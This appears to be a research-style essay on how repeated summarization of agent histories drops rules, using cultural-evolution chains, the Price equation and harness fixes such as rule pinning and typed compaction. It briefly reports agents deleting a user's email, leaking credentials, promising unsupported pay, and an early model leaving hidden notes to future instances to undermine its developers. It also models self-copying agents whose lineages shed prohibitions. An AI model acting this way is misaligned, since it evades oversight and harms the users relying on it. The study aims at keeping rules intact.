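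If that bias extends to work instructions, a rule might last longer if it states the danger, as in "edits to payments could charge customers twice". This is a guess from experiments on stories and product reports, which are very different from coding sessions, and each experiment had only five chains. Counting what remains also misses what a model adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* analyzed the additions too, and 1,068 people rated the emotions in the retellings. It found that the emotions in ChatGPT's versions stayed stable, and it raises the possibility that the model keeps negative details while adding material that balances them.

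*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, over 100 steps. It started with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details in it. Each step was a new call to the model with the instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. Across 100 chains, most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the text then stayed at about nine details. Names and places lasted, while poll figures, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared quickly.

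In further experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts with different levels of certainty moved toward the same moderate confidence. A tentative diagnosis in an agent's notes could become firmer in this way, as happened in some of the summaries that Chen, Chen and colleagues studied. A strict prohibition could soften for the same reason, though Ghafouri and Ferrara tested articles and arguments, not instructions.

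Smaller models can change the facts themselves. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short texts from English into another language and back, 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When Llama-3.1-8B translated it to and from Thai, the tenth version said a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth the money went to a small car after an explosion. A keyword test would have counted the number 50,000 as preserved, because it appears in every version the paper prints, even though its meaning changed from a car's value to a fine to a payout.

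Translation through French did much less damage than translation through Thai. Factual accuracy also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At temperatures near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held, while at the highest setting it kept falling. More restrictive prompts preserved more of the facts.

A capable model with a clear instruction can avoid nearly all of this loss, at least over a few steps. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote handoff notes with twelve facts each, including deadlines and prohibitions, and had a model copy the whole note into a new message six times in succession. With a strong commercial model, a separate reader could recover at least 97.3% of the facts from the final message in all five message formats tested. An instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers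 verbatim gave a perfect score. Having the model write an analysis at each step lengthened the messages but did not measurably change accuracy. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, recall after six steps ranged from 61% to 82%.

With the small model, fixed headings, including one for prohibitions, slowed the drift. Notes in that format lost about 5 points between the first and last steps, compared with 22 for free prose. But the small model lost about a fifth of the facts when it first sorted the note under the headings.

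Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step, and the error was still there at the sixth step in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The strong model's near-perfect results also came from a task with no length limit. A compactor has to make the record much shorter, so telling it to keep everything won't work.

### Attractors and cycles

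When chains that start from different texts end up with similar ones, researchers in cultural evolution call the end point an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turned the idea into two numbers. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 starting texts and measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. For each property they fitted a straight line:

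final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the text toward a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose the line for length has *I* = 300 characters and *s* = 0.4. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, while a text of 100 characters would have 340 and then 436. Both lengths approach 500, and the strength is 0.6.

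Perez and colleagues found such a fixed point for every combination of model, task and property. The pull toward it was strongest for toxicity, and toxic texts quickly became harmless. Among the tasks, the pull was weakest when the model rephrased the text without changing its meaning, stronger when it wrote a new text inspired by the original, and strongest when it continued the text. The position of the fixed point depended on the model. On average, texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

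The result of one step was often a poor predictor of the result after many. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Acerbi and Stubbersfield, by contrast, saw most of the change in the first summary. Their prompt asked for a shorter story, which forces a large cut at once, and they stopped after three steps, too early to see slow drift. Compaction probably involves both effects, with a large loss in each summary and a slower shift in the wording that remains.

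Some chains settle into a loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it soon returned to a sentence it had already written. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, it took much longer to repeat a sentence. With whole paragraphs, exact repeats were rare, although individual sentences still recurred.

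Geng and colleagues treat this process as a Markov chain, in which the next text depends only on the current one. The distributions that result from two different starting texts can't move further apart as the chain goes on, by a standard measure of difference. But they may never become identical, because a chain can have several separate loops, and the starting text then determines which one it enters.

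### Convergence to the prior

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007) studied chains in which every member learns by Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each belief before hearing anything. Each learner receives a message from the previous one, updates those probabilities, picks a belief at random according to the updated probabilities, and sends a message based on that belief. Griffiths and Kalish showed that, in the long run, the probability that a learner holds a given belief equals that belief's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

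The proof is short. Let *h* be one learner's belief, *d* its message and *h′* the next learner's belief. The probability of moving from *h* to *h′* is:

*P*(*h′* | *h*) = Σ_d *P*(*h′* | *d*) *P*(*d* | *h*)

Now suppose that *h* is already distributed according to the prior. Averaging over *h* turns *P*(*d* | *h*) into *P*(*d*), the overall probability of the message, and the sum becomes:

Σ_d *P*(*h′* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h′*)

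So the next belief also follows the prior, and a chain that reaches this distribution stays there. The chain will reach it from any starting belief as long as every belief can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't fall into a cycle.

A chain with two beliefs shows the process at work. Suppose that each learner thinks, before any message, that it is free to edit the payments folder with probability 0.7 and forbidden with probability 0.3. Each message states the sender's belief, but one in ten is wrong. After hearing "free", the next learner's probability of being free is:

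(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.955

After hearing "forbidden", it is:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.206

A learner that believes it is free sends "free" nine times in ten, so the next learner also believes it is free with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.88. After a learner that believes it is forbidden, the figure is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.28. Applying these two numbers repeatedly gives the chance that the current learner believes it is free:

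| Round | First learner believed "free" | First learner believed "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 76% | 55% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

Each round moves the chance of "free" about 40% of the remaining distance to 70%, so after ten rounds the first learner's belief makes almost no difference. More accurate messages only slow this process. If one message in a hundred is wrong, a chain that starts with "forbidden" has a 27% chance of "free" after ten rounds, but that chance still eventually approaches 70%.

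The result depends on how the learners choose. If each learner adopted the more probable belief and one message in ten were wrong, every learner would believe what it heard, and the chain would settle at 50%. If more than three messages in ten were wrong, every learner would ignore the message and believe it was free. Always choosing the most probable belief therefore doesn't lead the chain back to the prior, and it can turn a moderate preference into a certainty.

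Perez and colleagues avoid the Bayesian account because it assumes that language models have priors in the way people do. They calculate fixed points from the measured line alone. Both approaches still imply that after enough rounds the content depends mostly on the process rather than the original text.

### Regular patterns and exceptions

The linguist Simon Kirby used chains of learners to explain why languages have regular structure. In his models, each learner hears only part of the previous speaker's language and must infer the rest. Kirby calls this limit a bottleneck. A word unrelated to any other survives only if the next learner happens to hear it, but a regular pattern can survive even if the learner misses most examples, because a few are enough to reconstruct the others. Over many generations, the irregular parts tend to disappear, leaving the regular patterns.

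Suppose a language has 27 phrases, one for each combination of three shapes, three colors and three movements. If every phrase is an unrelated word, a learner who hears half of them can only guess at the rest. If each phrase combines a word for the shape, one for the color and one for the movement, there are only nine words to learn, and half the phrases will almost certainly contain all of them, so the learner can work out the rest. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, describes a similar effect in laboratory experiments, where random material passed along chains of people gradually took on regularities that human thinking favors.

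The developer's project has a rule, "Convert every folder to the new library," and an exception, "Except payments." If a summary drops the rule, a successor could still infer it from the thirty-nine folders already converted. Nothing else in the project implies the exception, so if one summary drops it, the next instance is likely to apply the rule to payments and list it as the last folder to convert. After that, the record is consistent and contains no sign that anything is missing.

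Applying this to agents is an inference, but it fits two effects in agents' memory. Repeated revisions can drift toward generic instructions, and rewritten lessons can lose their conditions. But language models don't always use a pattern to save space, as Zahn and Chana's test with repetitive pharmacology facts showed.

### How well these models describe an agent

In all of these chains, each member receives only the previous member's output, but an agent's successor may also have the project's files or exact copies of the user's messages. Every instance can return to the original of anything recorded there, so errors don't have to accumulate. The theory applies best to information that exists only in the conversation, which Salle and colleagues describe as unrecoverable.

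The chains also apply the same operation to the same text repeatedly, whereas an agent adds new work between summaries, which can reinforce a rule or make it harder to notice. Changing the operation doesn't necessarily stop the drift. When Geng and colleagues alternated between two models or two prompts, some sentences still recurred.

Experiments also run for more rounds than real sessions do. They last 50 or 100 steps, while the *TraceLab* sessions that compacted at all averaged 3.7 compactions, so most lineages in practice would end long before they settled. Over three or four rounds, the speed of the loss matters more than the end point, and that speed varies widely. Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing in six steps, while Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly half of the safety rules in one.

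The idea of a prior is most useful for rules that have disappeared from the summary, because a successor then falls back on its default behavior. In Chen's tests, models broke the rules in 30% of sessions after one compaction and in 47% when they had never received the rules. If each further summary lost more of the rules, the rate should rise toward 47%.

The two-state chain is misleading in that it lets a learner recover a prohibition that the previous learner had lost. That is realistic for a norm that every instance learned in training, such as not deleting production data, but nothing would lead a model to reinvent a ban on one folder in one shop's code.

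## Whether summarization selects among inherited traits

An agent that summarizes its history and carries on has one successor at each step, as in a chain of retellings. Traits can change along the way, but none can spread by leaving more successors than another, because that requires a population. Agents form a population when they start several copies of themselves, when users fork some sessions and abandon others, or when an operator shuts down some instances and keeps the rest running.

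### Random loss, transmission bias and selection

Suppose the developer runs a hundred instances and finds a month later that fewer of them have her payments rule. The compactor may be equally likely to drop any line in the record. It may drop rules like hers more often than other lines, which is a transmission bias. Or the instances that had the rule may have left fewer successors than the others, which is selection against the rule.

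Even random loss makes rules rarer. If every instance holds the same ten rules and each summary drops one at random, any given rule will be in about 90% of the next records. No rule is favored over another, but all become rarer because a successor can easily lose a rule by accident and will almost never regain one that way. Only a comparison of loss rates across rules can show whether the compactor drops a particular rule more often than the rest.

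Chance also affects how many successors an instance leaves. One might leave three because a user happened to open three windows that day. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to use the expected number of successors instead of the actual number, to remove the effect of luck.

These processes can operate on the lines of a record, which compete for room in the next summary, and on the agents that carry the records, which leave more or fewer successors. When a summary drops the developer's rule, one line has lost out to others at the level of lines, and a successor differs from its predecessor at the level of agents.

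### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) contains probably the most cited list of conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ in form or behavior, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and a parent's contribution to later generations correlates with its offspring's. The list doesn't mention genes, and Lewontin noted that culture could produce the correlation just as well. A summary can therefore serve as the means of inheritance if successor agents take after their predecessors.

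Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that this last condition demands too much. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if all its members then have equal numbers of offspring. Only the trait has to be heritable, not the reproductive advantage. Parents and offspring also need only be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations.

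Chen's experiment with nine rules gives a rough idea of how much resemblance survives a summary. After compaction, agents that had previously received a rule complied in 70% of sessions, while agents that had never received it complied in 53%. The predecessor's rule raised the successor's compliance by 17 points, compared with 47 points when the full history was in view. Chen's summaries were unusually short, so the 17-point gain probably understates the resemblance in everyday use.

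A person can also do the selecting, since Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection. When Summer Yue shut down the agent that was deleting her email, she ended a lineage that, by her account, had lost her instruction. Shutting instances down is only part of selection, because the remaining ones must also leave successors. But an operator who routinely stopped the agents that broke a rule and started new ones from the records of those that kept it would be selecting for the rule.

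The timing of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith compares two types of individual that always split in two, one after a day and the other after two days. If they start in equal numbers, the faster type makes up 97% of the population after ten days, because each of its original members has 1,024 descendants and each of the slower type's has 32. Similarly, the descendants of an agent that hands work to copies of itself every day would outnumber those of an agent that does so every other day, even if each instance left the same number of copies.

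### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from everything else that changes a trait. In Gardner's notation, slightly simplified, it is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an instance's value for the trait, for example 1 if it has the developer's rule and 0 if it doesn't. Δ*z̄* is the change in the average *z* from one generation to the next. The relative fitness *w* is the number of successors an instance leaves, divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an instance and its successors.

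The covariance measures selection, and it is positive when instances with the rule leave more successors than instances without it. The other term is the average change between predecessor and successor, weighted by the number of successors each instance leaves. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this term includes every change not caused by selection. It therefore includes both random loss and transmission bias.

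The equation follows from the definitions alone. The average among successors is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), because each instance counts in proportion to the number of successors it leaves. Subtracting the old average gives E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*). Since *w* averages 1, the first two terms together equal the covariance of *w* and *z*.

Suppose 50 of 100 agents have the rule. They leave an average of 1.2 successors each, and the other 50 leave an average of 1.0, perhaps because operators start more copies of agents that behave well. Summaries keep the rule 80% of the time, and no successor acquires it any other way. The overall average is 1.1 successors, so relative fitness is 1.2/1.1 for agents with the rule and 1.0/1.1 for the rest.

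Selection: 0.5 × (1.2/1.1) − 0.5 ≈ +4.5 points

Transmission: 0.5 × (1.2/1.1) × (−0.2) ≈ −10.9 points

The share of agents with the rule falls from 50% to 43.6%. A direct count gives the same result, since the carriers leave 60 successors, 48 of them with the rule, in a generation of 110.

The equation describes a change that has already happened and predicts nothing by itself, as Gardner points out. To look further ahead, we have to assume that the rates stay the same:

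| Share of summaries that keep the rule | Agents with the rule after one generation | Agents with the rule in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 51.8% | 70% |
| 90% | 49.1% | 40% |
| 80% | 43.6% | 0% |

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes this kind of outcome as a balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission. When summaries keep the rule 90% or 95% of the time, the two forces balance, so the rule neither spreads to every agent nor disappears. At 80% they never balance, because rare carriers compete almost entirely with agents that leave one successor each. Carriers can then maintain their share only if 1.2 times the retention rate is at least 1, which requires summaries to keep the rule at least 83% of the time.

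Summaries of real coding sessions kept about 63% of instructions like the developer's. At that rate, agents with the rule would need to leave about 1.6 successors for every one that other agents left, or the rule would eventually vanish from the population.

### A trait that declines although selection favors it

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations to show how misleading a trend can be. Each singer learned from five members of the previous generation, and the simulation tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, and learners copied accurately on average. In another, learners picked teachers at random but forgot a few surprising notes and replaced them with more obvious ones. In a third, singers with complicated songs attracted more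 learners, but forgetting outweighed their advantage.

Songs grew simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical. Selection caused the change where simple songs attracted learners, was absent where learners chose at random, and worked against the change where complicated songs were popular. Counting how many agents still have a rule likewise doesn't show whether selection caused a change. To identify the cause, researchers would have to record how many successors each instance leaves and what those successors receive. If each instance has exactly one successor, any change must come from transmission.

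Nettle explains why transmission matters more in culture than in genetics. Cells copy DNA regardless of what the sequence means, whereas people pass on a song or a story while pursuing other purposes, and those purposes shape the result. A summarizing model is more like a person retelling a story than a cell copying DNA, because it reads the whole record and judges what the next instance needs.

The equation also requires clear lines of descent, and Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. A compacted session meets this requirement because its record comes from a single predecessor. If twenty instances write to the same notes file and twenty more read it, each reader has twenty predecessors, and counting each writer's successors is no longer informative.

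### Lines competing for room in a summary

Selection can act on lines of text too. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) applies Price's equation to chemistry and cites his view that selection applies to collections of inanimate objects as well as to organisms. In summarization, a line has one successor if the compactor keeps it and none if the compactor drops it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' 50 agent configurations contained 622 safety rules and 2,257 procedures, so rules made up 21.6% of the two types combined. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 halved the text of 20 of these configurations, it kept 53% of the rules and 83% of the procedures. As a rough estimate, the same rates across all 50 would leave about 330 rules and 1,873 procedures, and the rules' share would fall to 15.0%. The whole 6.6-point drop counts as selection among lines, because procedures survived more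 often and no rule turned into a procedure.

The surviving lines can also change in meaning, and that change belongs in the transmission term. Human annotators reviewed rules that Zerhoudi and colleagues' program had counted as preserved and judged that 28% had become weaker, mostly after the heaviest compression.

When a population is divided into groups, the Price equation splits into three terms, for selection between groups, selection within groups, and transmission. Here each record is a group of lines. Selection between records occurs when some agents leave more successors than others, and selection within records occurs when lines compete for room. So the 10.9 points that the agents' rule lost in transmission may hide a good deal of selection among lines.

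Selection at the two levels can act in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a red mutant of the mold *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle suppresses the normal one inside a colony, but a colony that contains only the mutant dies. The normal particle therefore persists despite being suppressed within colonies. Among agents, a line such as "the user wants this finished today" might repeatedly displace a prohibition from summaries, while operators shut down the instances that then break the prohibition. The prohibition would survive in the population only if operators shut down such instances often enough to offset its loss from summaries.

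### A test for sorting

If some rules are more durable than others, the ones that survive several rounds of summarization should be the durable ones. In the five-round experiment by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 10% of the safety rules survived, more than the 4% expected if every rule had the same chance of being lost in every round.

Differences in how likely rules are to survive summarization would explain the excess. If a quarter of the rules had an 80% chance of surviving each round and the rest had a 44% chance, the first round would keep 53%, as measured, and five rounds would keep about 9%. Almost nine in ten of the rules left after five rounds would come from the more durable quarter.

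But other explanations fit the same two numbers:

- Later rounds may be easier for every rule, because the compactor reads a shorter text each time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compactors kept more constraints from shorter histories.
- The compactor may improve the rules it keeps, for instance by listing them under a heading, so that the next round is less likely to miss them. The rules would then have become durable instead of having been so from the start.
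- The difference may lie between files. If two of the 20 configurations had kept all their rules and the other 18 had lost all of theirs, the average would also be 10%.
- The scoring may be too generous. If the key-word test wrongly credited 6% of the lost rules, a true figure of 4% would appear as 10%.

The scoring explanation is plausible because the human annotators were much stricter than the program. The program counted 71% of rules as preserved for a method that drops common words, while the annotators accepted 41%. For a method that keeps the first half of the text, the figures were 64% and 41%. Errors this large could easily hide the gap between 4% and 10%.

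Running the same five rounds twice, with people checking the results, would be more informative. In the mixture above, a rule that survived one run would have about a 29% chance of surviving the other. If all rules were equally likely to survive, the chance would be about 9%, regardless of the other run's result. The comparison would have to be between rules in the same file, because differences between files could produce the same pattern.

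The evidence that summarization sorts traits by type is stronger. Procedures outlasted safety rules in the same summaries, and product descriptions outlasted scope exclusions in SWE-chat. What survives also depends on which model writes the summary, so two populations that started with the same records but used different models to summarize them could end up with different traits.

### Agents that copy themselves

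A self-copying agent starts new instances and gives them its record. Suppose an operator tells such an agent to keep a daily price report running and never to email customers. If the report counts as part of the work and the ban as a limit on it, and the SWE-chat rates apply, each instance would have a 6.2% chance of losing the goal and a 36.8% chance of losing the rule in every round. After five rounds, 73% of the instances would still have the goal and 10% would still have the rule. If the two losses were independent, about two-thirds of the instances would have the goal but not the rule.

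No one would have intended that result, and no instance would need to object to the rule for it to happen. However, the calculation uses rates from sessions in which a person was giving instructions, and it assumes that those rates stay constant. An agent that mentions the email ban in its daily notes might keep it much longer.

Rules about copying are a special case, because following them changes how many successors an agent leaves. Take a population in which half the agents have a rule to start no more than one copy, and the others start two. Summaries again keep the rule 80% of the time:

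Selection: 0.5 × (1.0/1.5) − 0.5 ≈ −16.7 points

Transmission: 0.5 × (1.0/1.5) × (−0.2) ≈ −6.7 points

The share with the rule falls from 50% to 26.7% in one generation. Selection causes most of this drop, since the share would fall to 33.3% even with perfect summaries. Conversely, a habit of starting two copies where others start one can persist as long as summaries preserve it more than half the time.

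Summarization can also select against goals that an agent picked up while working. An instance might conclude from one bad week that the sales team's figures are unreliable and start checking all of them. If the next task doesn't involve sales, a compactor has little reason to keep that conclusion. If each round of summarization had an 80% chance of keeping it, only 11% of lineages would still have it after ten rounds. A successor that lost it would fall back on the model's trained defaults, as the theory of convergence to the prior suggests.

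In this respect, summaries would pull unusual lineages back toward the behavior that the developers trained. Safety norms would return more readily than one company's policies, because only the norms are part of that behavior. A goal that produces work every day would be least affected, since each report or edit gives the compactor another reason to mention it.

### What researchers have measured

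No published study appears to have followed a lineage of self-copying agents through summaries, counting each instance's successors and checking which goals and rules those successors kept. The agents in the simulated market passed on mutated copies of their prompts, so their traits didn't have to survive a summary of earlier work.

The closest evidence concerns habits in an agent's memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is working. The agent saves a note about the procedure. When the developer asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes login credentials.

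They tested 20 tasks of this kind with four models on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. Before each task, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless developer conversations. The credentials contained unique strings, so a program could detect a leak in the agent's reply, files or tool calls. Leaks became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, and no agent pointed out the danger. The rise was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6.

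These agents keep their memory in plain files with no summarizer in between, so the habit passed from one session to another in the agent's own words. The note stayed the same throughout, but the later instance acted on it more often when more unrelated text surrounded it. An exact copy of a note can therefore lead to different behavior in different successors, and measuring retention would not detect this.

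The study also tested office assistants with eight memory designs. In one case, a memory system summarized emails saying that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stored the range as the figure for European staff. When a third employee asked, the agent promised £20,000. Neither email supported this promise, so summarizing had created a trait that no earlier record contained. Designs that searched widely and often returned summarized text tended to have higher violation rates, while one that kept only recent, unsummarized text stayed comparatively safe. The eight designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarization.

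Al-Tawaha and colleagues show why such studies need a control. As an agent processed 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, its violations accumulated, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore froze the memory at several points and gave every version the same questions. A study of self-copying agents could likewise give the same tests to instances from different generations and to a fresh instance with no inherited record.

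Models have also tried to pass messages to their successors. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of the model. Apollo found it leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself, among other attempts to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo said these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. This is evidence that a model can try to hand on a goal, but not that a successor would adopt it. Models also write to their successors routinely, as when Codex's summary prompt is used to produce a handoff.

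Text that an outsider plants in an agent's record can persist in the same ways as the agent's own notes.

### Copying the files unchanged

An agent that can start copies of itself can also copy its files without loss. It could give each successor its complete logs, notes and instructions instead of a summary. Inheritance would then resemble the copying of DNA, and the transmission term for the stored text would be zero.

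But the log of a long project outgrows the context window, so the successor can't read all of it at once. It has to work from a summary, a search or a fixed selection of files, and each of these can leave out a rule that is saved on disk.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often searches miss such rules. They mixed 33 passages of a shop's policy with 1,000 scientific documents and ran 50 searches, each with about 12 applicable rules. A keyword search that returned 50 results found 49% of the applicable rules, and a search by meaning found 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which picked 50 results from a list of 100 candidates, found 73%. If each rule had an independent 91% chance of being found, a search would find all 12 only about a third of the time. The scientific documents were also easy to tell apart from the shop's rules, whereas an agent's own logs would contain many passages that resemble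 the rules.

This reply is strongest for things that take up a lot of space, such as the reasons behind old decisions, and for anything a successor wouldn't think to look up. It is much weaker for a single goal, which can fit in one sentence. If the harness loads a file at the start of every session and the agent can edit it, the agent could use that file to pass the goal on through any number of generations. An operator's rule would last just as well in that file.

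For short traits, then, the outcome would depend less on the compactor than on who writes that file and when. An instance can copy only what it still has, so if the first summary drops the operator's rule and the agent writes the file on the second day, every later copy will lack the rule.

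## Ways to carry content past the summarizer unchanged

A harness can remove this dependence on the agent by copying a rule before the first summary and reinserting the copy after every compaction. Harnesses already treat the system prompt this way, Claude Code does the same with CLAUDE.md, and Codex does it with some of the user's messages. Researchers have extended the idea to rules that arrive mid-conversation. Their methods differ in how the harness finds the rules and what it drops to make room.

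### Pinning

Chen calls the simplest method constraint pinning. The harness extracts the rules from the conversation and stores their exact words in a buffer that the summarizer never processes. After each compaction, it inserts the buffer into the new context and checks that the context still contains every rule.

In the test with nine rules and seven models, pinning reduced violations after compaction from 30% to zero. A larger repeat with five models also had no violations (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.4%). The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and the harness adds those tokens once per compaction.

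An agent could also avoid violations by refusing too much. Chen therefore gave three models requests that resembled the forbidden ones but were allowed, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the spending limit. With pinning, the agents completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history. Each condition had 84 sessions, so the difference could partly be chance, but pinning didn't make the agents more likely to refuse allowed requests.

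Chen's sessions always end with a reason to break the rule, so these figures show how pinning performs when it has the most violations to prevent. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found no forbidden action in 90 test runs and concluded that a missing rule doesn't by itself show that an agent will misbehave.

Keeping the start of the history can work as well as pinning if the rule is there. In Chen's tests, agents broke the rule in 38% of sessions when the harness kept only recent turns, and in none when it also kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. Keeping the oldest turn would protect the developer's sentence about the payments folder if she wrote it in her first message, but not if she wrote it that afternoon. Pinning protected the rule with every kind of compaction Chen tested.

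Every instance in the lineage shares a pinned rule, just as it shares the system prompt. Because the rule is copied perfectly, it can persist even if agents that have it don't leave more successors than others. Pinning doesn't help a rule that limits how much agents copy themselves, because agents that follow it still leave fewer successors. Everything outside the pinned buffer still changes at the summarizer's usual rate.

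### Listing rules as the user states them

Each of Chen's sessions stated its rule explicitly at the start, which made the rule easy to find. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for conversations in which a rule may appear anywhere. It uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, without any extra training, and runs after every user message:

1. The model receives the new message, the agent's previous reply and the list of rules found so far. The reply helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list helps it avoid duplicates.
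2. It decides whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it is unsure, it records nothing.
3. For each new rule, it writes a one-sentence version and a short quotation from the message, and the harness adds both to the list.
4. When the harness compacts the history, it places the list after the summary.

The summarizer doesn't see the list, so a model rewrites each rule only once, on the day the user states it. The table compares the extractor with the average of six compactors. "Compliance" is the share of two-option questions on which gpt-oss-120b chose the answer that followed the rule.

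| Histories | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The model chose the right answer about half the time even when it had never received the rule, so the summaries alone added very little. The list did almost as well as manually placing the correct rule directly before the question, which gave 94% to 98% accuracy.

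The extractor took at most 13 seconds on a chat history of 100,000 tokens with about 257 user messages, or about a twentieth of a second per message. It took 0.03 seconds on a research session with one user message. It did worst on rules about what the agent may do, a category that includes the developer's ban and rules such as drafting emails without sending them. It caught 88% of these rules, compared with 97% of preferences.

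The extractor reads only what users write, so it misses rules in policy files or tool results, along with anything the agent worked out for itself. A successor would reliably inherit the ban on changing payments, but the fact that a test fails whenever the payments service is offline would be lost if any summary left it out. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the extractor adds a rule that the user never intended. In a long chat, even a 2% error rate per message would add about five false rules per 100,000 tokens.

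### Sorting the record by type

Zerhoudi and colleagues apply a different treatment to each type of line. Their compactor, TypeCompact, works as follows:

1. A model labels each line as a safety rule, procedure, belief, preference or past event. It does this once, when the line enters the record, and the label stays with the line. The program gives more weight to a rule from the system message than to one from a retrieved document.
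2. The program puts rules and procedures in a protected group, word for word. Lines that the model can't label confidently also go there.
3. It removes duplicates and adds up the length of the protected group. If the group doesn't fit the budget, the program stops and reports the result as unsafe.
4. It uses the remaining space for shortened beliefs and preferences and replaces past events with placeholders.
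5. It reduces each rule to a key phrase, such as a negation and its object, and checks that the phrase appears in the output. If the phrase is missing, the program restores the original line, or reports the result as unsafe when there is no room.

When TypeCompact halved the length of agent configurations, it kept every rule it had labeled. Over five rounds, its retention stayed at 96% from the second round onward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 10% at the end. TypeCompact's final check restored a missing rule 27 times during the tests. Its compaction needs no model calls and halved a configuration almost instantly, while Sonnet took 74 seconds and used about 48,000 tokens. However, the labeling beforehand takes nearly a second per line.

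Because of this protection, TypeCompact loses more beliefs and preferences. It kept about half of each at this length, whereas three simple ways of cutting text kept between 63% and 78%. A successor would be more likely to know which commands to run and what it must not do, but less likely to know that the server uses HTTPS or that the developer likes two-space indentation.

The 96% is also lower in practice than it looks because Zerhoudi and colleagues count only rules that the classifier recognized. Their best classifier recognized 93% of a set of hand-written rules. If it did equally well on real configurations, about 89% of the rules would survive the five rounds:

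0.93 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89

In the medical test, better retention did lead to better decisions. Agents decided correctly in 97.0% of the scenarios with TypeCompact, about as often as with the full text, and in 92.5% with Sonnet's summaries. TypeCompact lost nine of the 200 warnings, all of which the classifier had failed to recognize as rules.

### The smallest budget that can hold every rule

No compactor can keep all the protected lines word for word in less space than they occupy. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this total the minimum safe budget:

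*B*min = total length of all rules and procedures

Suppose a record of 10,000 tokens contains 1,200 tokens of rules and 2,900 tokens of procedures, all of which must be kept unchanged. The compacted record then needs at least 4,100 tokens. With a budget of 5,000, the compactor has 900 tokens left for the other 5,900 tokens of material. With a budget of 4,000, it can't compact the record safely.

Protected text also accumulates. If each stretch of work adds 400 tokens of new rules and procedures, the protected group grows to 4,500 tokens at the second compaction, 4,900 at the third and 5,300 at the fourth. A compactor that worked well three times would have to stop at the fourth, even though no single rule had caused a problem. Protecting only the safety rules would postpone this, since they are much shorter than the procedures.

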